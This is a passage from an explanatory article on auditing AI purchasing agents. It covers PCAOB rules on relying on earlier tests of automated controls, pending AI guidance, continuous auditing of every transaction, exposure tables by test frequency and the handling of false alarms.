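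Fixed rules are easier to audit than AI reviewers. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that nobody has changed it and that the company's general controls over its software still work. Auditors can do this for a check that refuses orders above $5,000, as long as they also look at the table that contains the limit. An earlier test of an AI reviewer is less reliable, because its developer may update the model and the reviewer can make different decisions about the same order.

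If another firm runs the agent or enforces its limits, the customer's auditor can use a report from that firm's own auditor. A report that covers only the design of the controls isn't evidence that they worked. The customer's auditor also has to consider changes since the report, such as a new model, and whether the customer has carried out the controls it is responsible for. For example, a card company may correctly enforce a $10,000 limit that the customer meant to set at $5,000.

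These rules don't mention AI agents. The PCAOB plans more specific staff guidance on "super intelligence", covering its use by companies in financial reporting and by auditors, according to the board's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, updated in November 2026. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* notes that an earlier set of changes on technology in audits doesn't deal with AI specifically. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said the regulator had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, as Hood reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

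The body that sets international auditing standards also proposed a new definition of audit evidence for digital records in August 2026, and in November it published the first part of its guidance on auditors' AI tools, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guidance adds no new requirements. Until US rules are clearer, Deloitte's advice to agree early with auditors on what evidence will be enough seems sensible, because a company can't later save web pages as they appeared when its agent saw them.

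### Testing every purchase

Continuous auditing means testing transactions as they happen, or soon afterwards, instead of sampling them months later. The idea is much older than purchasing agents. In 1989 Groomer and Murthy proposed putting audit code inside accounting software to capture transactions that met an auditor's criteria. In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper described a system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories that monitored a large billing system and raised an alarm when its figures differed from what auditors expected.

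Some audit firms now test every transaction. Ho has since joined one, Oath CPAs, which connects directly to its clients' accounting and banking systems. The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* reports that, by Ho's account, Oath tests all transactions and charges 25% less than traditional firms. She has a business interest in the method, but she also says its main risks are that AI invents facts and that people accept its output too readily.

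Oath's work follows its clients' monthly or quarterly closes, so testing every transaction doesn't necessarily mean testing it quickly. Suppose a faulty agent wastes $500 an hour during a 40-hour week. That is $20,000 a week, well within a $75,000 weekly cap. Exposure then depends on how often somebody runs the tests, assuming that the first one finds the fault and stops the agent:

| Tests run | Most the agent can waste before the next test |
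|---|---|
| Monthly (about 170 working hours) | $85,000 |
| Daily | $4,000 |
| Hourly | $500 |

A test can prevent a loss only if it runs before the payment. Even an instant test is too late if the agent has already sent $5,000 of gift cards to a fraudster. Some tests can't run until after the payment, such as checking whether the monitors the agent ordered arrived or whether anybody uses the new software it bought.

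Testing every purchase also finds only the problems that somebody wrote a test for. An order for ten monitors that nobody needs can pass half a million automatic comparisons, while a person who looks closely at 60 purchases might ask what the monitors are for. The PCAOB's inspections of audit firms have the opposite problem, because they draw conclusions about a whole firm from a limited set of its audits. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis proposed concentrating on each firm's system of quality control and using individual audits to confirm how it works in practice. A company could check its agents the same way, by testing their spending limits and then examining a sample of purchases closely.

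A company can't rely on its outside auditor to test these purchases, because the PCAOB doesn't count an auditor's tests as part of the company's own controls, however often the auditor runs them. The company needs its own tests and someone to deal with the alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 1% of 2,000 daily purchases, that is 20 false alarms a day, or two hours of work at six minutes each. If staff silence the noisiest tests, COSO recommends that the rule suppressing the alerts expire. The most serious alarms should trigger the automatic stop directly.
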